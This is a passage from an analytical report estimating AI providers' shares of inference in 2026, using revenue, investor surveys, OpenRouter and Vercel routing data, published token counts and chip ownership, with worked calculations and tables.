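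Neither subtraction makes much sense for estimating inference. The bank's $100 paid for the same amount of AI work however the two companies divided the money, so a count by developer should use what customers paid. By that measure, Anthropic's figure needs no correction, but OpenAI's is too low by an amount that depends on Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models. To bring OpenAI level with Anthropic, customers would have had to spend roughly $3.9 billion on OpenAI's models through Microsoft in the first half of 2026, or about $650 million a month (slightly more if OpenAI's first-quarter revenue already included some of that spending). That is a large but possible sum, so OpenAI may have been much closer to Anthropic than the published totals suggest.

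A count by host would instead credit the $100 to whichever company ran the servers.

### From dollars to tokens

Converting revenue into tokens requires an average price. Suppose one developer earns $60 million a day at $6 per million tokens and another earns $40 million a day at $2. The first has 60% of their combined revenue but only 33% of the tokens, because it sells 10 trillion tokens a day and the second sells 20 trillion.

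A price list alone doesn't give the average price per token, because developers charge different rates for new input, cached input and output. The 40-step coding task described earlier used 178,000 new input tokens, 5.38 million cached ones and 20,000 output tokens. If the developer charges $5 per million for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output, the task costs about $4.08, or $0.73 per million tokens overall. Dividing that revenue by the advertised input price of $5 would give only about a seventh of the actual number of tokens.

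Price cuts also make it harder to estimate shares from revenue. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributed part of OpenAI's recovery to "aggressive price cuts". OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues grew at almost the same rate that quarter, so their revenue shares barely moved. But if both companies had charged the same average price in the second quarter, and OpenAI had then cut its price by 20% while Anthropic kept its own, OpenAI's token volume would have grown by 87%. Anthropic's share of the two companies' tokens would have dropped from 63% to 58%.

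Converting revenue to tokens works only when revenue depends on use. Subscribers pay the same fee whether they ask one question a month or run an agent every evening, and free users pay nothing. It is therefore safer to convert only API revenue and to estimate chatbot use another way.

### Why two investor surveys disagree

Surveys of buyers could fill the gap left by Google, because buyers can report what they spend even when sellers publish nothing. In December 2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, a major investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of enterprise spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, for a combined 88%. Menlo had surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies.

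Menlo's previous edition, published in July 2025, put Anthropic at 32%. That edition drew on about 150 respondents and measured usage, whereas the December one measured spending. A developer with above-average prices has a larger share of spending than of usage, so some of Anthropic's eight-point gain may come from the change in measure. It is impossible to tell how much from the two headline numbers.

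Anthropic's filing can now be used to test the 40% estimate. Menlo put the whole API market at $12.5 billion for 2025, so a 40% share would be $5 billion. But Anthropic recorded only $4.585 billion in revenue that year from all its products worldwide. If Menlo's total is right, Anthropic's share for the year was at most 37%, and it was about 29% if four-fifths of its revenue was usage-based, as in early 2026. The most likely explanation for the gap is that respondents described their spending late in the year, when Anthropic was growing very quickly. In that case, 40% may be a decent estimate for November but too high for 2025 as a whole.

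The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) ranked OpenAI first. In its survey of 100 executives at very large companies, published in early 2026, about 78% said their company used OpenAI's models in production, and 44% said the same of Anthropic's. This firm, too, has invested in the company it ranked first.

The two results can both be true. In a hypothetical market of ten companies, eight use OpenAI and four use Anthropic. Each of the eight spends $1 million with OpenAI. Three of the four spend $1 million each with Anthropic, and the fourth, which makes coding software, spends $10 million. OpenAI has twice as many customers, but Anthropic receives $13 million of the $21 million spent, or 62%.

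Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, according to Long Yue, and by September 2026 about 250 customers were spending more than $10 million a year. A survey of 100 or even 495 companies could easily miss most of these large customers, or include a few too many. The results also depend on the type of company surveyed. Very large firms often had contracts with Microsoft already, which made OpenAI's models easier to buy, while software start-ups were freer to choose. So a16z's survey is probably better evidence of how widely businesses had adopted each developer's models, and Menlo's of where the API money went. Neither is a good guide to late 2026, since Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone was 3.7 times its revenue for all of 2025.

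### The 89% estimate for start-ups

In May 2026 the technology news site The Information found that OpenAI and Anthropic took 89% of AI start-up revenue. Their share of all AI revenue is lower, because the start-up total leaves out everything Google and Microsoft earn from AI.

The effect could be large. Suppose AI start-ups earn $100 in total, $89 of it going to OpenAI and Anthropic. If Google and Microsoft earn another $50 from AI, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share drops from 89% to 59%. If Google and Microsoft earn $100, it drops to 45%. But some of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from selling OpenAI's models, and a count by developer would credit that revenue to OpenAI. If it were $20 of the $50, OpenAI and Anthropic would have 73%.

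Payments between start-ups, by contrast, make the 89% too low. A start-up that sells a coding assistant may pay much of its income to Anthropic or OpenAI for the models behind it, and adding up every start-up's revenue counts that money twice. If total revenue was $100 and the smaller start-ups paid $5 of their $11 to the two big developers, customers outside the group spent only $95. The pair received $89 of that, or 94%.

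## Estimating shares from model-routing platforms

Revenue is hard to convert into tokens, and Google publishes no usable revenue figure for Gemini. Routing platforms help with both problems because they count tokens for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Chinese developers and dozens of others. The most detailed public data come from OpenRouter, an American company whose customers used 210 trillion tokens in one week of November 2026. Vercel, a cloud company for web developers, runs a similar service called AI Gateway. But the customers of these platforms are an unusual group, and OpenRouter probably handles only about 2% of the world's tokens.

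### What OpenRouter records

Suppose a programmer in Lyon wants DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to explain an error message. Her software sends the request to OpenRouter with the model's name. Several companies host that model, so OpenRouter picks one, say the American company DeepInfra, and forwards the request. DeepInfra runs the model and returns the answer with a token count. OpenRouter passes the answer on, charges her DeepInfra's price plus a fee of about 5%, and saves a record.

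According to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), such a record contains the time, the model, the host, the number of input and output tokens, and some technical details such as speed, but not the text itself. The model's identifier starts with its developer's name, as in "deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash-20261017", so adding up tokens by that name gives each developer's share. Adding them up by host gives each host's share of the same traffic, and few other sources allow both calculations. The record doesn't include who owns the chips, so if DeepInfra rents its hardware, OpenRouter's data doesn't show from whom.

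OpenRouter's token counts need careful interpretation. *Get rankings daily*, the documentation for OpenRouter's public data, explains that each count comes from the host's or developer's own tokenizer. Most of the tokens are cached input. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), a tracker that collects OpenRouter's public figures for each host, shows that out of every 1,000 tokens Anthropic's own service processed for Claude Opus 5.5 on OpenRouter on 27 November 2026, about 890 were cached input, about 100 were new input, and about 8 were output.

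Counting requests instead of tokens gives a different ranking. In the week of 19 October 2026, Google received 20.1% of text requests on OpenRouter, second to DeepSeek with 26.5%, yet none of the ten most-used models by tokens was Google's. Presumably Google's customers sent many short requests, while DeepSeek's ran agents that reread long histories.

### The same traffic by developer and by host

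| Measure | Date (2026) | Largest single share | Top-three share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, by developer | Week of 19 October | DeepSeek, 26.5% | 65% |
| Tokens, by developer | 16–22 November | DeepSeek, at least 38% | At least 49% |
| Tokens, by host | 27 November | DeepSeek, 16.7% | 37% |
| Estimated spending, by host | 27 November | OpenAI, 26.4% | 68% |

The second row is a minimum because it includes only the most-used models listed in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026). DeepSeek's two leading models handled 80.4 trillion of the week's 210 trillion tokens. The host figures come from Vantage.

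Measured in tokens, developers look more concentrated than hosts, mainly because any company can host open-weight models. DeepSeek's models had at least 38% of the tokens, but its own servers handled only about 17% five days later, so other hosts were probably running more than half of the work attributed to DeepSeek in a count by developer. Other companies can host GPT-6 or Claude only with the developer's permission.

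Closed models can have several hosts too. On 26 August, Vantage had separate entries for three services that sell Claude. Anthropic's own service handled 176 billion tokens, Claude Platform on AWS 259 billion and Amazon Bedrock 252 billion. The "Anthropic" entry held about a quarter of the three services' total, though some of Bedrock's tokens were for other developers' models. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, so the 68% in the table combines it with Anthropic's own service, and also combines Google's two entries. If these entries were counted separately, the top-three share of spending would be 58%.

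One day's host shares can also be badly unrepresentative. Vantage's figures imply that Tencent, the Chinese technology company, had about 47% of all tokens on 20 November and only 12.5% a week later. On 20 November, the hosts would have looked more concentrated than the developers. But that peak may be wrong, because Vantage's daily figures for 16–22 November imply a total of roughly 300 trillion tokens, compared with OpenRouter's own 210 trillion. The difference might arise because OpenRouter's rankings exclude requests that customers keep private, or Vantage may have overcounted.

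OpenRouter's routing software also affects the measured shares. If a customer doesn't specify a host, the software picks one, and for a long time it mostly picked the cheapest. OpenRouter has since announced a new routing engine that weighs speed and reliability as well as price. A host could gain or lose a large share after such a change even if its service and customers' choices stayed the same. Developer shares are less affected because customers normally choose the model themselves.

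The spending figures also need correcting for cache discounts. Vantage's *Methodology* explains that the default estimates multiply tokens by list prices and ignore discounts for cached input. For Claude Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own service, this method put spending on 27 November at $2.21 million. At the discounted input price, which Vantage also records, the same tokens cost about $0.40 million. Other hosts also give cache discounts, so the shares are less distorted than the dollar amounts, but the estimates probably overstate the share of any host whose customers mostly run long agent tasks.

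### From 100 trillion tokens in 2025 to 900 trillion a month

The largest published study of these records is by Aubakirova and colleagues, who worked at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z. They analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from billions of requests, concentrating on the 13 months from November 2024 to November 2025. They labelled each model as open-weight or proprietary, and as Chinese or not, and added up the tokens for each week.

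Proprietary models from outside China averaged 70% of weekly tokens over the year. Open-weight models from outside China averaged 13.7%, and Chinese ones 13.0%. The Chinese open-weight share rose steeply, from as low as 1.2% at the start to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Competition among open-weight models also increased. Two DeepSeek models had more than half of all open-weight tokens in late 2024, but a year later no single model had more than a quarter.

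Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that their data are observational and that the available models, their prices and users' preferences all influence the results. They inferred users' countries from billing addresses, which can be wrong for a company that pays centrally for offices in several countries. They identified what people used the models for with an automatic classifier that read the start of about 0.25% of prompts. They admit that the platform misses some kinds of use, but still call it "a representative lens" because of its global scale and diversity. Those qualities don't make it representative, since a very large sample can still contain the wrong mixture of people.

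The study described the open-weight share as having reached an equilibrium at roughly 30%, but that level lasted about half a year at most. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, found that open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens he could assign to named models in June 2026. The combined share of OpenRouter's tokens held by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fell from about 70% in June 2025 to about 30% a year later, and Chinese open-weight models gained most of the share they lost.

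The platform's weekly volume has since grown from 7.18 trillion tokens in late November 2025 to 127 trillion in the week of 7–13 September 2026 and 210 trillion in the week of 16–22 November, a rate of about 900 trillion a month.

The reports that Chinese models have "exceeded" American ones for 30 weeks compare only the leading models. In the November week, six Chinese models in the top nine had 111 trillion tokens and three American ones had 19 trillion. Models outside the top nine had the other 80 trillion, or 38% of the total. Even if all of those models had been American, the Chinese models would still have led by 111 trillion to 99 trillion. In September, the unassigned tokens could have reversed the order. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 20th Straight Week* (2026) reported 61 trillion tokens for the Chinese models and 22 trillion for the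 American ones, which left 44 trillion unassigned.

In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the seven days to 7 December, DeepSeek's two leading models accounted for 91 trillion tokens, 62% of the top ten's total. The next developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, had 16 trillion across two models, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 10 trillion. DeepSeek's most popular model was still far ahead, although its token count had fallen 28% since the previous week.

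A provider's use can rise even as its share falls on a platform growing this quickly. Anthropic's own service processed 6.8% of OpenRouter's tokens on 1 July and 1.5% on 27 November, but its token count was 15% higher on the second date because the whole platform had grown about fivefold. The three American models in November's top nine handled 2.7 times as many tokens in a week as all of OpenRouter had a year before.

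### Tokens and spending on Vercel

Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* covers seven months of traffic up to April 2026, from more than 200,000 teams of software developers. It gives shares of both tokens and spending, and the two disagree about which developer leads:

| April 2026 | Tokens, all uses | Spending, all uses | Tokens, consumer uses | Spending, consumer uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 61% | 7% | 26% |
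| Google | 38% | 21% | 28% | 15% |
| OpenAI | 13% | 12% | 15% | 18% |

The top three companies have a combined share of 77% by tokens and 94% by spending. The largest single share is 38% of tokens and 61% of spending, with a different company leading on each measure.

In consumer uses, Anthropic's share of spending was 3.7 times its share of tokens, so customers paid 3.7 times the average price for each Claude token. They paid about half the average price for Google's tokens, which came mostly from the cheap Gemini Flash.

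Anthropic's share of the computing in this category depends on why Claude cost more. If a Claude token took no more chip time than anyone else's, Anthropic's share was 7%, and the higher price was margin or a premium for quality. If a Claude token took twice as much chip time as the average token from the other developers, the share was 13%. If prices were exactly proportional to chip time, it was 26%. The true share was probably between 7% and 26%, since the higher price probably reflects both model size and margin.

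Neither token share nor spending share measures a provider's share of finished work, although spending might at least show where the work matters most. Vercel argues that customers spend more per token where mistakes would have serious consequences, but its figures by use only partly support this. Agents doing back-office work, where errors can have legal or financial consequences, accounted for 15% of tokens and 6% of spending, while personal assistants accounted for 40% and 20%. Back-office work therefore cost less per token than personal assistants did. However, Anthropic had 71% of back-office tokens and 87% of back-office spending.

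The spending figures are also partly estimates. Some teams use the gateway under contracts they signed directly with a developer, and Vercel doesn't know what they pay. It therefore values all tokens at published prices, which probably overstates spending on any developer that gives large customers a discount.

### How small and how unusual the sample is

Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, an analysis by the research firm Sacra, put OpenRouter's traffic in summer 2026 at about 250 trillion tokens a month. That was roughly 1% of the world's tokens, which implies a world total of about 25,000 trillion a month. By November, OpenRouter's traffic had grown 3.6-fold. Its share would still have been 1% if the world total had grown just as fast, 1.8% if the total had doubled, and 3.6% if it hadn't grown at all. About 2% seems a sensible guess, though the world total is a rough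 estimate.

Anthropic's accounts provide an independent check. At list prices, usage of the three Claude services on OpenRouter came to about $7.4 million on 27 November. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion works out to about $185 million a day, so OpenRouter would account for 4% of it. But list prices ignore cache discounts, and allowing for them cuts the total for the two highest-earning Claude models almost fivefold. If that holds for all three services, the share is a little under 1%. Anthropic was probably earning more per day in November than in the third quarter, which would make the share smaller still.

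OpenRouter's 2% sample is not random. The people who use OpenRouter differ from other AI users in several ways, and most of the differences favour cheap open-weight models. A random sample of 2% could be adequate, since opinion polls sample a far smaller share of the population.

The first is price. A developer who signs up for a service that lists prices for hundreds of models probably compares them, and can switch models with a small change to the software. An employee whose company has bought everyone a ChatGPT account has no reason to compare prices or switch.

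OpenRouter's fee gives large customers a reason to avoid it. A company that spends $10 million a year on models would pay OpenRouter about $500,000 for routing, so it may prefer to negotiate with Anthropic or OpenAI directly. A comparison from late 2025 gives an idea of how much business goes directly to providers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), a16z's post announcing the study of OpenRouter, put the platform's traffic at just over 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's own API was handling about 8.6 trillion.

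Free offers distort the token shares even more directly. On 26 August, free services handled about 5.2 trillion of the 18.4 trillion tokens in Vantage's data, or 28%. Most of these went to "stealth" models, which developers offer under code names to test them before release. Nobody can assign such tokens to a developer until the developer comes forward. In late October, a free version of the Chinese model MiniMax M3.1 Flash reached 12.6 trillion tokens in a week. By early December it had dropped out of the top ten, and the paid version had 4.6 trillion. Much of the demand seems to have existed only while the tokens were free.

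OpenRouter's data also exclude use of the ChatGPT and Gemini apps, AI answers in search engines, models that businesses run on their own machines, and a developer's internal work. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) states that the figures describe its own traffic and "not the whole market".

Perhaps the clearest evidence of bias is how much the two platforms' figures differ. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had 77% of Vercel's tokens in April 2026 but only about 30% of OpenRouter's in June. Shares change quickly, but two months are unlikely to explain most of that gap. Both companies sell access to many of the same models through one interface, yet they have attracted very different customers. If the top developers' share can differ by a factor of two or more between such similar services, there is little reason to expect either figure to match the share among people who use neither.

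### Prices and switching

The data are much better suited to studying how customers behave when they have a choice, and economists have mostly used them for that. Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated a short-run price elasticity of demand just above one. At an elasticity of exactly one, a developer that cut its price by a fifth would process 25% more tokens and earn the same revenue.

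In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) asked why customers used open-weight models so little. Closed models had about 80% of tokens in their OpenRouter data, even though they cost around six times as much on average. Nagle and Yue calculated that customers could save about $25 billion a year by switching wherever an open model was both cheaper and at least as good. This estimate assumes that the rest of the market resembles OpenRouter, so it is much less certain than the price comparison. Their question also soon became dated, because OpenRouter's customers switched to open models in large numbers over the following months.

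But the models with the most tokens did not receive a matching share of spending. Liu (2026), in *Chinese Models First in Usage for 30 Straight Weeks*, a Chinese-language article for the news outlet Yicai, reported OpenRouter's spending by task. DeepSeek's most popular model had 31% of the platform's tokens in the week of 16–22 November, but only 5.2% of spending on writing and changing code, the largest programming task Liu described. Claude Opus 5.5 led that task with 22%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model released in October, was already second with 10.1%, so Chinese developers were beginning to win some of the better-paid work.

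Customers on routing platforms can switch models quickly. OpenAI's share of spending on Vercel tripled between March and April 2026, after the company released new models. Teams that sent more than 10 million requests in April regularly used an average of 35 models. About 3.5% of all requests on the gateway succeeded only after the first attempt had failed and the software had tried another route. A developer can lose its share of customers like these within weeks. This is evidence against assuming that today's leader will keep its customers, although people who choose a routing platform are the ones who want switching to be easy. A bank with a two-year contract and a security review for every new model would switch much more slowly.

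Estimating a world share requires data from outside the platforms. If OpenRouter handled 2% of the world's tokens and open-weight models processed 70% of those, that traffic would add 1.4 percentage points to open-weight models' world share. Their world share would be 11.2% if they processed 10% of the tokens everywhere else, and 40.6% if they processed 40%.

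## Estimating shares from published token counts

Several of the largest AI companies publish how many tokens they process. These totals include much of the use that routing platforms miss, but they are seldom comparable because each company decides which products to include, what period to cover and when to publish. The available figures suggest that Google processed roughly a quarter of the world's tokens in spring 2026. That estimate ranges from a fifth to a third under different plausible guesses about the companies that publish less.

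### What the companies report

Google publishes the longest regular series of token counts. With each set of quarterly results, it reports how many tokens per minute its own models process for customers who use its API directly. The figure was 7 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Pichai, 2025), over 10 billion in the fourth quarter (Pichai, *Q4 earnings call*), more than 16 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Alphabet, *2026 Q1 Earnings Call*, 2026) and about 22 billion in the second (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it was nearly 32 billion (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026), about 4.6 times the level a year earlier.

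Google also publishes a much larger total for all its products, including search and the Gemini app. In October 2025, that total was 1.3 quadrillion (1,300 trillion) tokens a month. *I/O 2026*, a speech at Google's developer conference (Pichai, 2026), put it at over 3.2 quadrillion by May 2026, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier.

OpenAI's counts cover only its API. The company reported processing 6 billion tokens a minute at its developer conference in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). The technology news site The Stack reported a figure of more than 15 billion tokens a minute from OpenAI's funding announcement at the end of March 2026. Microsoft's count covers the API of Foundry, its service for running models from many developers. Tunguz quotes Microsoft as saying it processed over 100 trillion tokens in the first quarter of 2025, half of them in the quarter's last month.

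The most convenient source for China is Thompson (2026), an independent analyst's running tally of AI output. It lists the country's official total as 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and estimates that ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the chatbot Doubao, was generating 15.75 trillion output tokens a day at the end of 2025. Where Thompson has only a company's total, he assumes three input tokens for every output token, so the ByteDance estimate corresponds to a total of about 63 trillion tokens a day.

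Converting these to tokens per second takes one division each:

- Per minute, divide by 60. OpenAI's 15 billion becomes 250 million.
- Per day, divide by 86,400. China's 140 trillion becomes 1.62 billion.
- Per month of 30 days, divide by 2.592 million. Google's 3.2 quadrillion becomes 1.235 billion.
- Per quarter of 90 days, divide by 7.776 million. A total of 40 quadrillion becomes 5.14 billion.

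| Scope | Who | Date | As published | Million tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | Microsoft Foundry | March 2025 | 50 trillion a month | 19 |
| API | OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 billion a minute | 100 |
| API | Google | October 2025 | 7 billion a minute | 117 |
| API | Google | February 2026 | 10 billion a minute | 167 |
| API | OpenAI | March 2026 | 15 billion a minute | 250 |
| API | Google | April 2026 | 16 billion a minute | 267 |
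| API | Google | May 2026 | 19 billion a minute | 317 |
| API | Google | July 2026 | 22 billion a minute | 367 |
| API | Google | October 2026 | Nearly 32 billion a minute | 533 |
| All products | Google | May 2025 | 480 trillion a month | 185 |
| All products | Google | July 2025 | 980 trillion a month | 378 |
| All products | Google | October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion a month | 502 |
| All products | Google | May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion a month | 1,235 |
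| Internal developer tools | Google | May 2026 | 3 trillion a day | 35 |
| All uses (estimate) | ByteDance | End of 2025 | 63 trillion a day | 729 |
| Whole country | China | March 2026 | 140 trillion a day | 1,620 |

The three token counts Google published on one day in May 2026 show how much a count depends on what it includes. If the all-product total includes the API, as it presumably does, API customers accounted for about 26% of it. If it also includes Google's internal coding tools, the company's own developers accounted for another 3%. Most of the rest must have come from search, the Gemini app and assistants in products such as Gmail.

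Some customers now use as many tokens as whole providers used to process. Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used about 60 trillion tokens in a month, and Thompson's tally lists these as Claude tokens. That is more than Foundry processed for all its customers in March 2025.

### Google's quarter of the world total

Calculating a provider's share also requires a world total. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Exponential View, a technology research and newsletter business, of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter across all providers, or about 5.14 billion a second. Google's 1.235 billion a second is 24% of that.

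Two other estimates suggest that the world total is about right. Thompson estimated that Chinese developers produced about 29 trillion output tokens a day at the end of 2025, nearly half the world's output. That implies a world total of about 60 trillion output tokens a day, or 240 trillion including input, which is 2.8 billion a second. Epoch AI puts growth at around tenfold a year, and at that rate the total would have reached 5.1 billion a second by about the start of April. Asplund estimates about 25 quadrillion tokens a month for summer 2026, or 9.6 billion a second, which the same growth rate would reach by about July. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three estimates probably start from many of the same company announcements.

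Thompson's split between countries fits less well. Four times 29 trillion is 116 trillion tokens a day for China at the end of 2025. The official total three months later was only 21% higher, but in a market growing tenfold a year it should have been nearly 80% higher. Either the estimate was too high or the official count leaves something out. The official count for China is 31% of Exponential View's world total, well short of half.

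Mismatched dates are a bigger problem for the 24%. Epoch AI published the comparison on 25 May, so the 40 quadrillion probably covers an earlier period than Google's May figure. If it covers January to March, it should be compared with Google's monthly volume in mid-February. Assuming steady growth between October 2025 and May 2026, that volume was about 2.2 quadrillion, which lowers Google's share to 16%. If the estimate is closer to a running rate for the spring, Google's share remains 24%.

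Google's share was probably falling anyway. Its token total across all products grew 6.7-fold in the year to May 2026, slower than Epoch AI's figure of tenfold a year for the world. Six more months at those rates would lower Google's share from 24% to about 20%.

### Why a quarter of tokens may not be a quarter of the work

Much of Google's volume comes from jobs that nobody specifically asked an AI to do. AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026. To write one, a model may read several web pages and produce a few sentences, which the person searching may not look at. All the tokens it reads and writes count toward the same total as those an agent uses to repair a database.

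Google also relies heavily on small models. Pichai said in July that demand was especially strong for Flash, the cheaper and faster Gemini line, and customers on Vercel paid about half the average price for Google's tokens. If a Google token takes half as much computation as the average token elsewhere, Google's 24% of tokens is 14% of the computation. If it takes a fifth as much, the share is 6%. The cost of serving a given amount of Gemini use fell by 78% during 2025, so by the end of the year the same spending could serve about 4.5 times as much use. Google's token count could therefore rise steeply without a matching rise in the number of chips in use.

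Counting input with output can distort the share in either direction, depending on what everyone else's customers are doing. Epoch AI assumes that Google's models read 8 tokens for every one they write, which gives about 137 million output tokens a second. What share of the world's output that represents depends on the ratio elsewhere:

| Input tokens per output token at Google | Input tokens per output token elsewhere | Google's share of output |
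|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 (Thompson's assumption, typical of chat) | 12% |
| 8 | 8 | 24% |
| 8 | 25 (Epoch AI's figure for coding agents) | 48% |

The scenario in the last row is a real possibility. If coding agents generate most of the traffic at Anthropic and OpenAI, those companies' totals contain far more repeated input than Google's. Google's share of newly written text would then be about twice its share of all tokens.

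The ratio for Google is a guess. Thompson gets a lower one, about 3.3 to 1, by assuming that 300 trillion of Google's 1.3 quadrillion monthly tokens are output. But the 300 trillion is an estimate of what OpenAI's models generated, so the calculation works only if Google's models generated the same amount.

Double counting would also make Google's share too low. A request to Claude through Amazon Bedrock could appear in both Anthropic's volume and Amazon's, so a world total that adds up providers may include it twice. If a tenth of the 40 quadrillion tokens is duplicated, Google's share rises from 24% to 27%. Thompson notes that models running on phones and laptops are largely uncounted, which would make Google's share too high. Token totals may also represent images and video poorly, and people had made more than 50 billion images with Google's Nano Banana model by May 2026.

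The analysis above treats Google as a developer and host. Google accounts for more AI work as a chip owner, because it also rents out its own AI chips, called TPUs. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it planned to use up to a million of them.

### Mixing API counts with all-product counts

Google and OpenAI were processing tokens through their APIs at about the same rate in spring 2026. Google's rate was 267 million tokens a second in late April, 7% above OpenAI's 250 million about a month earlier, a negligible gap given how fast both were growing. Their rates were also close in autumn 2025, at 117 million and 100 million. The totals in each company's latest announcement as of spring 2026, 1,235 million for Google and 250 million for OpenAI, differ by a factor of 4.9 but aren't comparable because they cover different products. Google's includes every search summary and Gemini app conversation,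 while OpenAI's leaves out ChatGPT, which had more than 900 million weekly users.

The correction gives the relative size of two API businesses. It can't show which company runs more AI overall, because that would require a token count for ChatGPT.

*People use AI more than you think*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, makes this mistake when it puts Google's token processing at almost ten times that of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The ratio matches Google's 480 trillion tokens a month for all products and Microsoft's 50 trillion for the Foundry API alone. Counting only API traffic, Microsoft may have been ahead. Tunguz puts Google's API traffic at about 8.3 trillion tokens a month in December 2024, and by October 2025 it was about 300 trillion. If it grew at a constant percentage rate between those dates, Google's API processed roughly 26 trillion tokens in March 2025, around half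 of Microsoft's volume.

*Beyond a Trillion* (Tunguz, 2025) has the same mismatch in scope and also confuses a daily figure with a monthly one. It reports that Google processes 574 times as many tokens as Foundry. Microsoft's 50 trillion tokens a month is about 1.7 trillion a day, but Tunguz treated the 1.7 trillion as a monthly figure and divided it by 30 again. Correcting this reduces the ratio to about 20. About half of what remains comes from comparing Google's July total, which had doubled since May, with Microsoft's March total. The rest comes from the difference in scope.

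Customer counts are just as easy to misread. Google reported that nearly 350 cloud customers had each processed more than 100 billion tokens in December 2025, and Microsoft reported that over 250 customers were each on course to process more than a trillion in a year. Google's threshold was slightly higher, since 100 billion a month is 1.2 trillion a year, and more customers had passed it. Tunguz mistakenly treated Microsoft's threshold as ten times higher. These counts are also little help in estimating volume. Microsoft's 250 customers would together process at least 250 trillion tokens a year, or about 8 million a second, but that minimum is less than half the rate Foundry had already reached in March 2025.

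### Guessing the missing volumes

When Thompson compiled his estimates in February 2026, he had no direct token counts for Anthropic or xAI, so he estimated them largely from revenue. OpenAI's figure covers only its API, so ChatGPT's tokens have to be guessed. Amazon matters less in a count by developer, because Bedrock mostly runs models from Anthropic and other companies, but the count would still need a figure for Amazon's own models.

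Evidence on ChatGPT's token use mostly compares it with other assistants. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* reports a Barclays analyst's late 2025 estimate that OpenAI's consumer products used more than twice as many tokens as Gemini's, although Google processed by far the most tokens of any AI developer overall. That ratio has probably changed. Rijo cites data from the measurement firm Comscore in which ChatGPT's share of American prompts to seven assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Neither comparison can be converted into a token count for ChatGPT unless Google publishes one for the Gemini app alone.

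Epoch AI's 2025 assumption of 16 trillion tokens a day for ChatGPT, or 185 million a second, can serve as a low guess. A high guess can be four times that, which is roughly what ChatGPT would have reached by spring if it had grown at the world rate.

Anthropic's token count is much harder to estimate. If 80% of its second-quarter revenue came from customers who paid by use, those customers spent about $1,180 a second. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a request with 8,000 tokens of input, 1,000 of output and no caching averages $7.22 per million tokens. If all of Anthropic's traffic were like that, its models processed about 160 million tokens a second. The 40-step coding task, with its heavily cached input, costs only $0.73 per million. If all the traffic were like that instead, the figure would be 1.6 billion, more than Google's. Neither extreme is likely,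 and both estimates leave out Claude's subscribers.

| Million tokens a second, spring 2026 | Low guesses | High guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| China | 1,620 | 1,620 |
| OpenAI's API | 250 | 250 |
| ChatGPT | 185 | 740 |
| Anthropic, usage-based sales | 160 | 1,600 |
| Everyone else | 100 | 1,000 |
| World | 3,550 | 6,445 |
| Google's share | 35% | 19% |

Tunguz described his 2025 guesses for OpenAI and Anthropic as "from thin air", and that description also fits the row for everyone else. Exponential View's 5.14 billion is near the middle of the range.

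Google isn't certain to be the largest, either. With the high guess for Anthropic and low guesses for the rest, Anthropic has 32% of the world's tokens and Google 25%. ByteDance could also be the largest. If it grew at the world rate from the end of 2025 to March 2026, it was processing about 1.3 billion tokens a second in March, slightly more than Google did two months later. That would be 80% of China's official total, which seems high but not impossible.

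The combined share of the three largest companies is also uncertain. If ByteDance stayed at its end-of-2025 volume, the three had 68% of the world's tokens with the low guesses and 59% with the high ones. If ByteDance grew at the world rate, they had 84% and 64%. Three companies therefore probably processed more than half of the world's tokens in spring 2026, but we can't tell from these figures which of them processed the most. An exact count for Anthropic, with cached input listed separately, would narrow the range more than an exact count for any other company.

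## Estimating shares from chips and serving capacity

Even when a company doesn't publish its token count, its chips can be traced through Nvidia's accounts, electricity figures and satellite photographs of data centres. Estimates from these sources show that ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. At the end of 2025, five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, but the five largest AI developers were probably using less than half of what was running.

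### Who owns the chips

The five owners are the hyperscalers Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, mostly in its own TPUs. The other four had about 46% together, and the two largest of them must have held at least half of that, so the top three owners' share was at least 48%. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

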